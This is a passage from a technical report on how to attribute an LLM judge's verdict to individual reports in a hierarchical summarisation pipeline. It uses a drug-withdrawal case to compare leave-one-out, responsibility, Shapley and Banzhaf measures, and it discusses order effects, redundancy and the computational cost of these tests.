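Neighbouring reports may also affect how a model weighs each report. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment in which models gave documents lower scores after judging highly relevant ones. If summarisers behave similarly, removing the biopsy report would make the reports after it look more serious, which would partly hide the effect of removing it, even with fixed groups.

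The investigator shuffles the ten reports in the group, runs that order with and without the biopsy report, and repeats with new orders. Using the same orders in both conditions prevents a favourable order in one of them from being mistaken for an effect of the evidence. *RAGE Against the Machine* (2024) describes an explanation tool that tests removal and reordering separately, which shows whether a new order alone can change the answer. Ten reports have 3,628,800 possible orders, so either approach has to rely on a sample.

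Averaging the judge's probabilities over many orders removes most of the dependence on any single order. Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, tested two small models on 3,059 questions, each with two possible answers and 3 to 60 evidence passages. They used 16 orders per question and shuffled passages only within six bands, so no passage moved far. The spread between orders grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages.

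Their theorem gives a reason for this pattern. Suppose moving a passage from place *t* to place *t* + 1 changes the judge's log-odds by at most an amount proportional to 1/*t*. For *n* passages, the upper limit on the average spread is then proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1),

which is about 2.8 for 10 passages and 5.2 for 100. A tree whose calls each read only ten texts should therefore limit the effect of order within each call, although changes from several layers can still add up.

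Chlon and colleagues also tested a rule for deciding whether a model should answer or abstain. It made the right choice on 94.7% of 528 questions with three orders, 96.2% with six and 97.1% with 12. The rule used the correct answers as input, and a regulator doesn't have those, so these figures mainly suggest that a few orders capture most of the benefit. Averaging does little to correct errors that persist in every order. In the tests by Paruchuri and colleagues, a majority vote over three orders raised accuracy from 62.9% to 64.8%, and six orders gave 64.0%.

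Averaging predictions across orders is valid only if the order carries no meaning. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) prove that if reordering leaves the task unchanged, the average prediction does at least as well in expected log loss as the prediction from a randomly chosen order. Log loss penalizes giving low probability to the right answer. Reports on different patients can usually be reordered without changing the task. But if a report says that an injury healed after the patient stopped the medicine and returned when treatment resumed, the sequence of events is part of the evidence, so the investigator must not shuffle the report's sentences.

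*PICASO* (2025) describes a way to remove the effect of order in some models by processing each passage separately and combining the resulting internal states. With this method, removal tests identified the relevant passage more accurately than when the model read the passages one after another in a single text. The method was built for state-space models, which compress what they read into a fixed-size memory, so a regulator can't simply apply it to an ordinary commercial judge.

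### Decisive in what share of orders

An investigator can report how often an item is decisive rather than a single yes or no. For each of 20 random orders, they run the judgment several times each with and without the item, then compare the majority verdicts. If the verdict flips in 14 orders, the item is decisive in 70% of the sampled orders (95% Wilson interval 48 to 85%). Repeating the procedure with an irrelevant report in place of the item shows how many of those flips could come from chance or rearrangement.

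The average effect belongs next to that share. Suppose the judge orders a withdrawal in 90% of runs with the biopsy report, whatever the order. Without it, the rate falls to 40% in 12 of the orders and stays at 90% in the other 8. The report is decisive in 60% of the orders. But averaged over all 20, the rate without it is

(12 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.9) / 20 = 0.60,

so the averaged verdict is still "withdraw". Someone who saw only the average would miss that the report often decides the case.

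The choice of order, like the choice between path and full reruns, depends on the regulator's purpose. The original order is suited to explaining one past decision, while random orders are better for assessing the procedure in general.

### Which reports share a summary

In a tree, grouping can determine whether a weak signal reaches the judge. Suppose ten reports, each with a weight of 0.3, describe the same unusual liver injury, and the other evidence is neutral. A summary again mentions a danger only when its group's total exceeds 1. If all ten reports are in one group, the total is 3.0 and the summary mentions the injury. If the same reports are in ten different groups, each group's total is 0.3 and no summary mentions it.

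Removing any one of these reports would probably change nothing under either grouping, but an insertion test on the same report can give different results depending on the group it is added to. A report of weight 0.3 produces a warning when added to a group at 0.8 but not when added to a group at 0.

Grouping similar reports should therefore make weak patterns easier to notice, but it can hide a report that resembles no other. *HERCULES* (2025) describes a system that groups texts by similarity and can show the summarising model only those nearest the centre of each group. A biopsy report among dozens of routine enzyme readings could lie far from the centre, in which case the model would never read it. The system can instead choose examples at random, which would give the report a chance of being read.

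These predictions about grouping come from a simple threshold model, not from experiments. A direct test would swap the biopsy report with a routine report of similar length from another group and change nothing else. If the two groups feed different second-layer summaries, this means rerunning five calls (two in the first layer, two in the second and the final verdict). The 1,000 reports would be the same before and after the swap, so if the verdict flipped across repeated runs, the cause would be the biopsy report's place in the tree.

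## Items that repeat each other or matter only together

Removing reports one at a time can miss the evidence behind a verdict, even if the judge is perfectly consistent and every other report stays in its place. Suppose the record contains the biopsy report (A), a letter in which the patient's doctor describes the same biopsy in full (B), and a pharmacy record showing that the patient was taking the medicine when the injury began (C). The judge orders a withdrawal if it learns of the biopsy from either document and also knows that the patient took the medicine, that is, if it has (A or B) and C.

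| A (biopsy report) | B (doctor's letter) | C (pharmacy record) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | Withdraw |
| Present | Absent | Present | Withdraw |
| Absent | Present | Present | Withdraw |
| Absent | Absent | Present | Keep |
| Present | Present | Absent | Keep |
| Present | Absent | Absent | Keep |
| Absent | Present | Absent | Keep |
| Absent | Absent | Absent | Keep |

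Removing A or B alone doesn't change the verdict, because the other document still describes the biopsy. Removing both changes it, and so does removing C, the pharmacy record. An investigator who removed one document at a time would conclude that the pharmacy record decided the case and the biopsy was irrelevant. A and B are redundant because each establishes the same fact. C is complementary to them because the biopsy and the pharmacy record affect the verdict only together.

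### Four measures of the same verdict

*N* is the full set of *n* documents, and *v*(*S*) is the verdict when the judge reads only the documents in *S*, with 1 for "withdraw" and 0 for "keep". If the judge's verdict varies between runs, *v*(*S*) is the probability of "withdraw".

The leave-one-out score is the effect from an ordinary removal test:

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

It is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C.

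The degree of responsibility comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. It equals

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the item. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any supporter could have reversed the result alone, so each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before a single vote matters, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. In the medicine case, the verdict depends on A once B is gone. That is one change, which gives A a responsibility of 1/2. The same goes for B, and C has responsibility 1.

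The Shapley value, the average over all orders of arrival mentioned earlier, is the sum, over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, of

[|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in *S* come before *i*. Three documents can be ordered in six ways. A completes the case for withdrawal only in the order C, A, B, and B only in C, B, A. C completes it in the other four, so the values are 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists four conditions and notes that only this rule satisfies all four. The scores add up to the total effect, interchangeable items get equal scores, an item that never changes anything gets 0, and if the quantity to be shared is a sum of two parts, each item's score is the sum of its scores for those parts.

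The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every combination of the other documents instead of every order:

(1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × the sum over *S* of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

A changes the verdict in only one of the four combinations of B and C (C present, B absent), so its value is 1/4. B's value is also 1/4. C changes the verdict in three of the four combinations of A and B, so its value is 3/4. These values add up to 1.25, which is fine for measuring how often a document matters but not for dividing up credit.

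| Measure | A | B | C | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | Would the verdict change if only this document were missing? |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | How close is the verdict to depending on this document? |
| Shapley | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | What share of the verdict is due to this document, averaged over orders of arrival? |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | How often would this document matter if each of the others had an even chance of being present? |

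Three of these measures are versions of one calculation. Suppose each of the other documents survives summarising with probability *r*, independently. A then changes the verdict with probability *r*(1 − *r*), because C must survive and B must not. For C, the probability is 1 − (1 − *r*)², because at least one of A and B must survive. Setting *r* = 1 gives the leave-one-out scores, *r* = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf values, and averaging over all values of *r* from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values. If two layers of summaries each keep a finding 90% of the time, *r* is 0.81, and the probabilities are 0.15 for A and 0.96 for C. A regulator that has measured how often its own summaries keep a finding can use that rate for *r* instead of a standard choice.

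### Verdicts with several sufficient causes

The zero scores for A and B show a well-known failure of but-for reasoning. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates it with a forest fire on a day when lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match. Each event, including the fire, is a variable that equals 1 if it happened and 0 if not. If either the lightning or the match was enough, the fire is the maximum of those two variables. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had happened, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire. If the wood was so wet that it took both, the fire is the minimum of the two, and each is a but-for cause. The same events happened in both versions. Similarly, a regulator can't tell from the original run alone whether two reports were redundant or complementary.

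The usual fix is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which the legal scholar Richard Wright set out in 1985. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Wright built on the work of J. L. Mackie and on a largely identical test by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that actually held and that was enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. A and C together are enough for a withdrawal, but C alone isn't, so A is a cause. B is a cause for the same reason. A complaint about damaged packaging is not a cause, because any set that is enough with it is also enough without it.

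Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars preferred Wright's analysis to Hart and Honoré's, and that no critic had undermined Wright's central idea. But Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, fears that a related idea of causal sets in the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, will lead courts to find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause nor sufficient for the harm.

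Weigand's worry also applies to long records. Suppose the judge orders a withdrawal when the total weight of the evidence exceeds 1, and the record consists of forty reports of tiredness that weigh 0.05 each. The order requires at least 21 reports, and any 21 are enough, so each of the forty is a necessary element of some sufficient set. Calling them all causes is correct but not very informative. The degree of responsibility measures how much each one matters. Nineteen other reports would have to be removed before the verdict depended on any particular one, so each has a responsibility of 1/20.

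Chockler and Halpern also discuss a harder case, in which one sufficient cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw is not a cause under the but-for test. If a model records only who threw, both children are causes, with responsibility 1/2 each, but if it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy is the only cause.

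Something similar can happen when A and B are in the same group of ten reports. The summariser may take the biopsy finding from A and leave out B as a repetition. If the investigator removes A, the new summary takes the finding from B and the verdict stays the same. To find out which document supplied the finding for the original verdict, the investigator has to check the stored summary, which serves the same purpose as a record of whose rock hit. If the summary includes a detail that appears only in A, such as the pathologist's name, that is good evidence that the finding came from A.

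American courts apply their insertion test for withheld evidence to the items as a group. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) requires judges to consider the evidence "collectively, not item by item". A Louisiana jury had convicted Curtis Kyles of murder without hearing that an eyewitness had first described the killer as much shorter and more heavily built than Kyles, that an informant whom the defence accused of framing Kyles had repeatedly changed his story, or that a police list of cars at the scene didn't include Kyles's. The appeals court had repeatedly dismissed individual items as immaterial. The Supreme Court also assessed each item's force separately, since "there is no other way", but it then weighed their combined effect and ordered a new trial. It noted that the withheld items would have reinforced one another and the testimony of Kyles's friends and family.

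### How often long documents repeat a fact

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured repetition in two sets of test questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. Each question comes with a marked location for the answer. The researchers looked for copies, meaning other places that establish a required fact on their own. They found copies for 19.5% of the questions in the main sample from MMLongBench-Doc and 28.1% in MMDocRAG, where a search has already selected relevant passages.

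Both figures are probably too low. A language model, Claude, labelled the copies, and two people who rechecked 60 of the questions found some it had missed. Correcting for these would raise both figures to about a third, although the estimate of missed copies is based on only 15 questions from each set. Copies affected 14 of 26 questions (54%) about financial reports, where several statements often give the same figure, but only 4% of those about tutorial slides. A regulator's file is probably more like the financial reports, because a hospital, a doctor and a manufacturer may all describe the same patient.

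Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that people often run together:

| Name | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Region necessity | Does the answer change when one location is hidden? | Hide that location |
| Fact dependence | Does the answer change when the fact is hidden everywhere? | Hide every location that states it |
| Source attribution | Which location did the model take the fact from? | No combination of hidden locations can show this |

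If documents A and B both describe the biopsy, hiding A, B or both can't show which one the model used, because the results would be the same in either case. The earlier choice between removing a document and removing a finding determines whether the test measures region necessity or fact dependence.

Yuan and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving four models six pages at a time, always including a copy of the required fact. They covered the relevant lines with grey boxes in the page images, and replaced them with a marker for a text-only model. When only the marked location was hidden, 76 to 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20 to 53% when every known location was hidden. Among individual answers, 41 to 56% stayed correct with one location hidden but not with all of them hidden, so a test on a single location would have missed their dependence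 on the fact. Hiding an equal area chosen at random changed only 3.7 to 10.1% of answers.

The test used only 25 to 32 answers from each model, and the researchers chose cases that had copies, so these percentages don't apply to removal tests in general. Some answers stayed the same even after the full masking because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo, so the measured effect is smaller than the true one.

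Yuan and colleagues tested a method for finding the copies automatically. A model writes down the fact given at a location, along with its key words and numbers. Software collects other passages that contain those words or resemble the fact, and the same model checks whether each passage establishes the fact by itself. For each of the three models in the full comparison, hiding every passage that passed this check closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding every location on the researchers' own list.

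A simpler method hides every passage that contains a key word or number. It reduced survival even further but covered three times the area, and only 27% of the extra passages it hid were real copies, compared with 61% for the checked method. A figure such as "41%" can have several unrelated meanings in the same document. In the medicine case, deleting every report that contains the word "biopsy" would also remove other patients' biopsies.

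Across whole documents, the checked method found only about 55% of the pages with copies. It did better in the masking test because it only had to find copies within six pages. A detector with an independent 55% chance of finding each copy would find all three remaining mentions of a biopsy about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). An unchanged verdict after automatic removal is therefore weak evidence that the finding didn't matter, unless someone has also searched the record by hand.

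### Leave-one-out scores with duplicates

Tests with deliberate duplicates show that leave-one-out can miss all of the value that items contribute. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider three AI agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent has a Shapley value of 14/3 but a leave-one-out score of 14 − 14 = 0, so the leave-one-out scores account for none of the 14 points.

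Jiang and colleagues also compared leave-one-out scores with Shapley values for teams of three agents that answered medical questions. The rankings agreed at 0.575, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When they assumed that every agent had an identical twin, agreement fell to 0. That follows from the set-up, because removing an agent changes nothing if its twin remains. The result for the original teams is more informative, because partial overlap was enough to distort the scores. In one case, the Shapley values of agents A, B and C were 3, 11 and 0, and the leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0. These numbers are consistent with A earning 6 points on its own, all of which B would also have earned. Leave-one-out gives neither agent credit for the shared 6 points, while the Shapley value gives each of them 3.

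*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten sentences, including two that state a new drug dose and two that name the officer who issued it. A small neural network trained to value sets of sentences computes *v*(*S*). The four duplicated sentences have leave-one-out scores between −0.1 and 0.1, about the same as sentences on hallway lighting and the time of a meeting, but their Shapley values are between 0.5 and 0.8. A sentence cancelling the old dose has no duplicate and scores about the same on both measures (1.2 and 1.3).

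On ordinary test questions, however, Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the Shapley method ranked a useful sentence above a useless one 78.4% of the time, compared with 77.9% for leave-one-out, which took less than half as long to compute. Leave-one-out is therefore a reasonable choice for a record with few repetitions, but the investigator has to check for repetitions first.

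### Credit for items that work together

With complementary items, leave-one-out errs in the other direction and counts the same credit several times. Shah, whose replay method for AI agents came up earlier, describes a failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. If the investigator fixes one step while holding the other at its bad value, the failure disappears, so each step appears fully responsible and the two effects add up to about 2. If the investigator lets the other step vary, that step will usually go right anyway, so each step appears to have almost no effect and the sum is close to 0.

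In Shah's simulated test, each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. If both steps keep their bad values, failure is certain. The chance of failure falls to 0.3 if one is redrawn and to 0.3² = 0.09 if both are. The total effect to be shared is therefore 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

| Comparison | Effect of one step | Sum for both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw one step while the other stays bad | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 | 1.40 |
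| Redraw one step while the other also varies | 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | 0.455 | 0.91 |

Shah's program used random samples to estimate Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and about 0 for a third step that had no influence.

A pair of documents can be tested for interaction directly by comparing four versions of the record:

*v*(both) − *v*(only the first) − *v*(only the second) + *v*(neither).

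A positive result means the documents complete each other, and a negative one means they repeat each other. For A and B with C present, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For A and C with B absent, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. But with B present, it is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, because B already supplies what A would add. The test can therefore miss that two documents work together when a third is present, so the investigator should report what else was in the record.

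Jiang and colleagues use an expansion that includes interactions of every size. If each letter stands for 1 when the document is present and 0 when it is absent, the example becomes

(A or B) and C = AC + BC − ABC.

The last term corrects for counting the verdict twice when all three are present. Splitting each term equally among its documents gives the Shapley values again: 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for A, and 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 for C. Each additional document doubles the number of possible terms, so a long record requires estimates from samples.

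### Searching for flipping sets

A flipping set is a group of items whose joint removal changes the verdict, and putting any one of them back restores the original verdict. Flipping sets can differ in size. The example has two, {C} and {A, B}.

If every item either supports the verdict or has no effect, an item's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest flipping set that contains it. Responsibility can therefore serve as a measure of robustness, as Chockler and Halpern point out for computer systems. If no item has a responsibility above 1/3, removing any two items would not change the verdict.

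Finding these sets by testing every combination is impractical in a long record. The regulator's 1,000 reports form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. At 20 reruns per pair, testing the pairs alone would take about 10 million reruns. Leave-one-out scores don't narrow the search, because both reports in a redundant pair score 0, just as irrelevant reports do.

The difficulty remains even if the investigator knows exactly how the judge works. Chockler and Halpern cite a proof that deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete when every variable has two possible values, so no known method is fast in every case. To compute a report's degree of responsibility, the investigator could ask whether 500 other changes are enough to make the verdict depend on that report, then try 250 or 750, and so on. For 1,000 reports, this takes about ten questions, but each can be as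 hard as an NP-complete problem.

Finding one flipping set is much easier than finding all of them or the smallest one. The investigator starts from a record without any of the reports, where the verdict is "keep", and restores them one at a time. If the verdict is still "keep", the report stays in. If it changes to "withdraw", the investigator removes the report again. The reports still missing at the end form a flipping set. This takes about 1,000 tests instead of hundreds of thousands.

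The result depends on the order in which the investigator restores the documents. In the example, restoring A and B first leaves the verdict at "keep", and C then changes it, so the procedure ends with {C}. Restoring C first leads to {A, B}. A regulator who stopped after one search might learn about the pharmacy record but not the biopsy, or the reverse.

The shortcut also assumes that restoring a report never weakens the case for withdrawal. In a real record, the doctor might confirm the biopsy in the letter but blame another drug. The investigator should therefore finish by restoring each missing report separately and checking that the verdict changes.

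Random variation is another problem, since one wrong verdict early on can change the rest of the search. Jiang and colleagues had a judge mark answers three times at temperature 0. With all the agents' answers present, the three verdicts split two to one on 5% of the marking criteria, but 22% of the criteria had a split for at least one subset of the agents, because each additional subset is another opportunity for a chance result.

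Grouping reports by the fact they establish makes the search more manageable. If the record contains 60 separate facts relevant to the verdict, there are only 1,770 pairs of facts to test. Removing every report of a fact together also keeps redundant copies from hiding its effect on the verdict. The search still depends on accurate grouping, because a necessary fact can look dispensable if the investigator misses a copy of it.

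### Averages and yes-or-no questions

Average credit is suited to dividing something up, such as a payment. Patel and colleagues want AI search engines to pay websites for the information in their answers. For each point in an answer, their measure counts only the support from the best available source. If one site's support scores 0.6 and another's 0.9, the sites share the first 0.6 equally and the second site keeps the remaining 0.3, which gives 0.3 and 0.6. Two websites that provide the same fact should probably share a payment, rather than get nothing because the other exists.

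A regulator usually has a different question, such as whether to reopen the case after a hospital retracts the biopsy report. The report's Shapley value of 1/6 isn't enough to decide that. If the hospital retracted the report because it lacked a signature, the doctor's letter still describes a real biopsy and the verdict stands. If the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples, the letter is wrong too, and the verdict flips without both documents. The regulator needs to remove everything the retraction discredits and rerun the judgment.

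A report can have the same average effect on two verdicts even though removing it flips only one of them. Suppose there are three reports, and one verdict requires all of them while another requires at least one. In both cases, each report has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Removing a single report flips the verdict in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second. Responsibility differs between the cases: each report scores 1 in the first and 1/3 in the second.

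An average can also make a necessary finding look negligible. Suppose ten documents describe the biopsy instead of two, and the verdict still requires at least one of them plus the pharmacy record. A description changes the verdict only if it is added second, right after the pharmacy record. Each description therefore has a Shapley value of 1/(10 × 11), or about 0.009, while the pharmacy record gets 10/11. An investigator who discarded every document with a score below 0.01 would remove all ten descriptions and flip the verdict.

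## What the test costs and how the cost is reduced

A regulator who wants to find every decisive report has to test all 1,000. With full reruns, that takes 1,000 × 111 = 111,000 model calls. Path reruns regenerate only the verdict and the two summaries that depend on the removed report, so they take 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 calls. Placebo reruns add 100 × 3 = 300 calls, because the ten reports in each group share a path and can use the same placebo rerun.

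Those totals cover one run per condition. After correcting for 1,000 tests, the regulator needs about 60 runs per condition to detect a fall in the probability of "withdraw" from 0.8 to 0.4. That comes to 60 × 3,300 = 198,000 calls.

If *n* reports form groups of *b* at every layer, the tree has *d* = log *n* / log *b* layers of calls. Then

full rerun = *n*/*b* + *n*/*b*² + … + 1 = (*n* − 1)/(*b* − 1) calls,

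path rerun = *d* calls.

Testing every report once takes *n* times as many calls as testing one report. For 10,000 reports in groups of ten, this is 11.1 million calls with full reruns and 40,000 with path reruns.

Calls also differ in price, since providers charge by the token. If a report has 1,000 tokens and a summary has 200, a first-layer call that reads ten reports takes in 10,000 tokens, while a later call that reads ten summaries takes in 2,000. The bottom layer therefore accounts for most of the price of a path rerun, and tests that change only the upper layers are much cheaper.

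### Screening from the top down

The tree itself offers a shortcut, because removing one summary near the top removes everything beneath it.

1. Remove each of the ten second-layer summaries in turn and rerun the final judge. This takes 10 × 1 = 10 calls.
2. In the branch whose removal matters, leave out each first-layer summary in turn, rewrite the second-layer summary and rerun the judge. This takes 10 × 2 = 20 calls.
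3. In the group that matters, remove each report in turn and rerun its path. This takes 10 × 3 = 30 calls.

Each repetition takes 60 calls instead of 3,000. In general, the number of calls is *b* × *d*(*d* + 1)/2, so a record ten times as large takes only 100. With the token counts above, the 60 calls use about 200,000 input tokens, compared with 14 million for rerunning the path for every report.

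Top-down screening is a form of group testing, which began as a way to screen large populations for infectious diseases. *Leveraging Axis-Aligned Subspaces for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Group Testing* (2025) distinguishes adaptive designs, where earlier results determine the next groups, from designs that fix all groups in advance. Top-down screening is adaptive. The paper also notes that noise can make a group with an active member test negative, or a group without one test positive. If each of the three steps has an 80% chance of detecting the biopsy report, the screen finds it only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. The first step takes the least work to repeat, so it should be run many times.

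The screen also misses evidence that is duplicated in another branch, a problem that doesn't arise with blood samples. Suppose the biopsy report is in branch 2 and the doctor's letter describing the same biopsy is in branch 7. Removing either branch leaves the finding in the other, so neither removal changes the verdict and the search stops at the first step.

Removing the branches in pairs detects evidence that appears in two branches, and it takes 45 extra calls. When removing branches 2 and 7 together changes the verdict, the investigator leaves branch 7 out while screening branch 2, which leads to the biopsy report. They then restore branch 7, keep the biopsy report out, and screen branch 7 to find the letter. The whole search takes about 155 calls per repetition. It would fail if a third branch also held a copy, and testing every set of three branches takes another 120 calls.

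Opposing reports can also cancel out within a branch. Suppose the total log-odds are 0.5, the threshold is 0, and one branch contains the biopsy report (0.9) and a report that blames another drug for the injury (−0.9). Removing the branch leaves the total at 0.5 and the verdict at "withdraw". Removing only the biopsy report lowers the total to −0.4 and flips the verdict, but the screen never tests the parts of that branch separately. Testing all 100 groups, at two calls each, would test the two reports separately unless they share a group.

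Removing a branch can also flip the verdict when removing any one of its reports would not. If the total is 0.5 and a branch contains ten weak reports that weigh 0.1 each, removing the whole branch flips the verdict, but removing a single report doesn't. The search then correctly ends with a group of reports.

### Caching, groups, small models and pruning

*AttriBoT* presents several ways to reduce the computation needed to estimate how much less likely a model's response becomes when a given source is removed. Liu and colleagues first calculate how much computation the direct method takes. A model with *P* parameters performs about 2*P* arithmetic operations per token. With *c* sources of *T* tokens each, the model must read the other *c* − 1 sources for each of the *c* removals. The total is 2*PTc*(*c* − 1) operations, which grows with the square of the number of sources.

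Caching saves about half of this computation. A left-to-right model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so removing the sixtieth source doesn't change the model's calculations for the first 59, and the software can reuse them.

In group removal, the investigator first measures the effect of removing each paragraph, then tests individual sentences only in the few paragraphs with the largest effects. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately.

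A proxy model is a smaller model that stands in for the large one. It only has to estimate how likely the large model's response is with and without each source. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a related model with 70 billion, and scores from a related model with 1 billion had a correlation of 0.88. Pruning uses the proxy to discard most of the sources and then scores the rest with the large model.

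The table uses the paper's formulas with 100 sources, a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter proxy (*P*′). Pruning keeps *k* = 10 sources. Group removal uses groups of *H* = 10 and keeps *m* = 20 sources.

| Method | Operations | Theoretical speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each source | 2*PTc*(*c* − 1) | 1 |
| Caching | *PTc*(*c* − 1) | 2 |
| Proxy | 2*P*′*Tc*(*c* − 1) | 8.8 |
| Proxy, then pruning | 2*P*′*Tc*(*c* − 1) + 2*PTk*(*k* − 1) | 8.1 |
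| Group removal | 2*PT*(*c*/*H*)(*c* − *H*) + 2*PTm*(*m* − 1) | 7.7 |

In practice, caching sped up the test by a factor of about 1.6. A 1-billion-parameter proxy alone saves a factor of 70, and Liu and colleagues saved a factor of more than 300 by combining methods. Scoring the sources then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, late 2026) describes an algorithm whose number of model calls does not depend on the number of sources. It turns each source's influence down gradually instead of deleting the source. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks, gives the immediate effect of turning down each source, for all sources at once. The algorithm then uses random combinations of sources to estimate how these effects change as the sources fade out completely. For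 an error of about ε, the number of calls is proportional to √(ln(1/ε))/ε, and the paper proves that no method with the same kind of access to the model can reduce this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee requires joint effects to shrink quickly as the number of sources involved grows. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a regulator using a commercial judge rarely has. The experiment used 12 short passages and a 1-billion-parameter model. Liaw and colleagues call it a proof of concept and note that removing each passage directly may be faster at that size.

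### Random removals and a sparse fit

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sources at once and works out afterwards which ones mattered.

1. Choose a random subset of the sources, keeping each with probability ½, and delete the rest.
2. Compute the probability *p* that the model would give its original response after reading only that subset.
3. Convert *p* to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear fit.
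4. Repeat for the planned number of subsets.
5. Fit the equation log-odds ≈ *a* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *v*ⱼ is 1 if source *j* was present and 0 if not.
6. Use each weight *w*ⱼ as the score of source *j*.

The fit in step 5 uses LASSO, a kind of regression that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to |*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|. The penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 random removals were enough for a good fit. Infinitely many sets of 98 weights fit 32 results equally well, so ordinary regression can't determine the weights, but LASSO can pick a useful set if only a few sentences matter. In this example two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. Forty reports of tiredness that each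 contribute a little would violate the assumption that only a few pieces of evidence matter.

Random removals also detect redundant items. Suppose the verdict "withdraw" requires the pharmacy record and either the biopsy report or the doctor's letter. A linear fit to the verdict, without the penalty or the log-odds step, then approaches the Banzhaf values given earlier (1/4 for the biopsy report, 1/4 for the letter and 3/4 for the pharmacy record). The biopsy report gets some credit, but the fitted equation also predicts that deleting only that report would lower the probability of "withdraw" by 0.25. Deleting it would actually change nothing, because the letter would still be there.

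Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use earlier results to choose each subset instead of choosing at random. This reduced the number of model queries by up to 30%.

In a tree, random removals lose most of their advantage. Deleting half of the 1,000 reports changes almost every group, so each subset takes 111 calls and 32 subsets take 3,552, which is more than a path rerun of every report requires. Random removals are more practical at the top of the tree, where deleting any combination of second-layer summaries takes a single call. There are only ten of these summaries, so the regulator can test all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

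### Budgets for interactions

A linear fit has no term for two items that matter only together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately treat "never" and "fails" as two positive words, although the praise comes from their combination. SPEX looks for such combinations in texts of up to about 1,000 parts. It assumes that only a few combinations matter and uses an error-correcting code to choose which parts to delete. Software can then identify the important combinations the way a receiver recovers a message from a noisy signal.

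*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 parts, and introduces a method that needs about a tenth as many. The method trains decision trees to predict the model's output from which parts are present, then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because important combinations usually contain smaller combinations that are also important. In two tasks, dropping one part from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time.

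In their main comparison, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* runs. For 1,000 reports, the lower figure is about 20,000 runs, or 2.2 million calls at 111 calls per run.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also read interactions from decision trees, and had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. Their method can then correct the trees' mistakes using the difference between the predicted and actual outputs, but the correction adds noise. For Shapley interactions among up to *k* items, the upper limit on the correction's variance grows in proportion to *n*ᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 items, a range that easily includes ten branches but falls far short of 1,000 reports. For medium-sized problems, it helped only with more than 10,000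 runs.

Ordinary Shapley values are expensive too. Chen and colleagues average each item's contribution over *M* random orders, which takes *M* × *n* evaluations. If the quantity being shared lies between 0 and 1, the sampling error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

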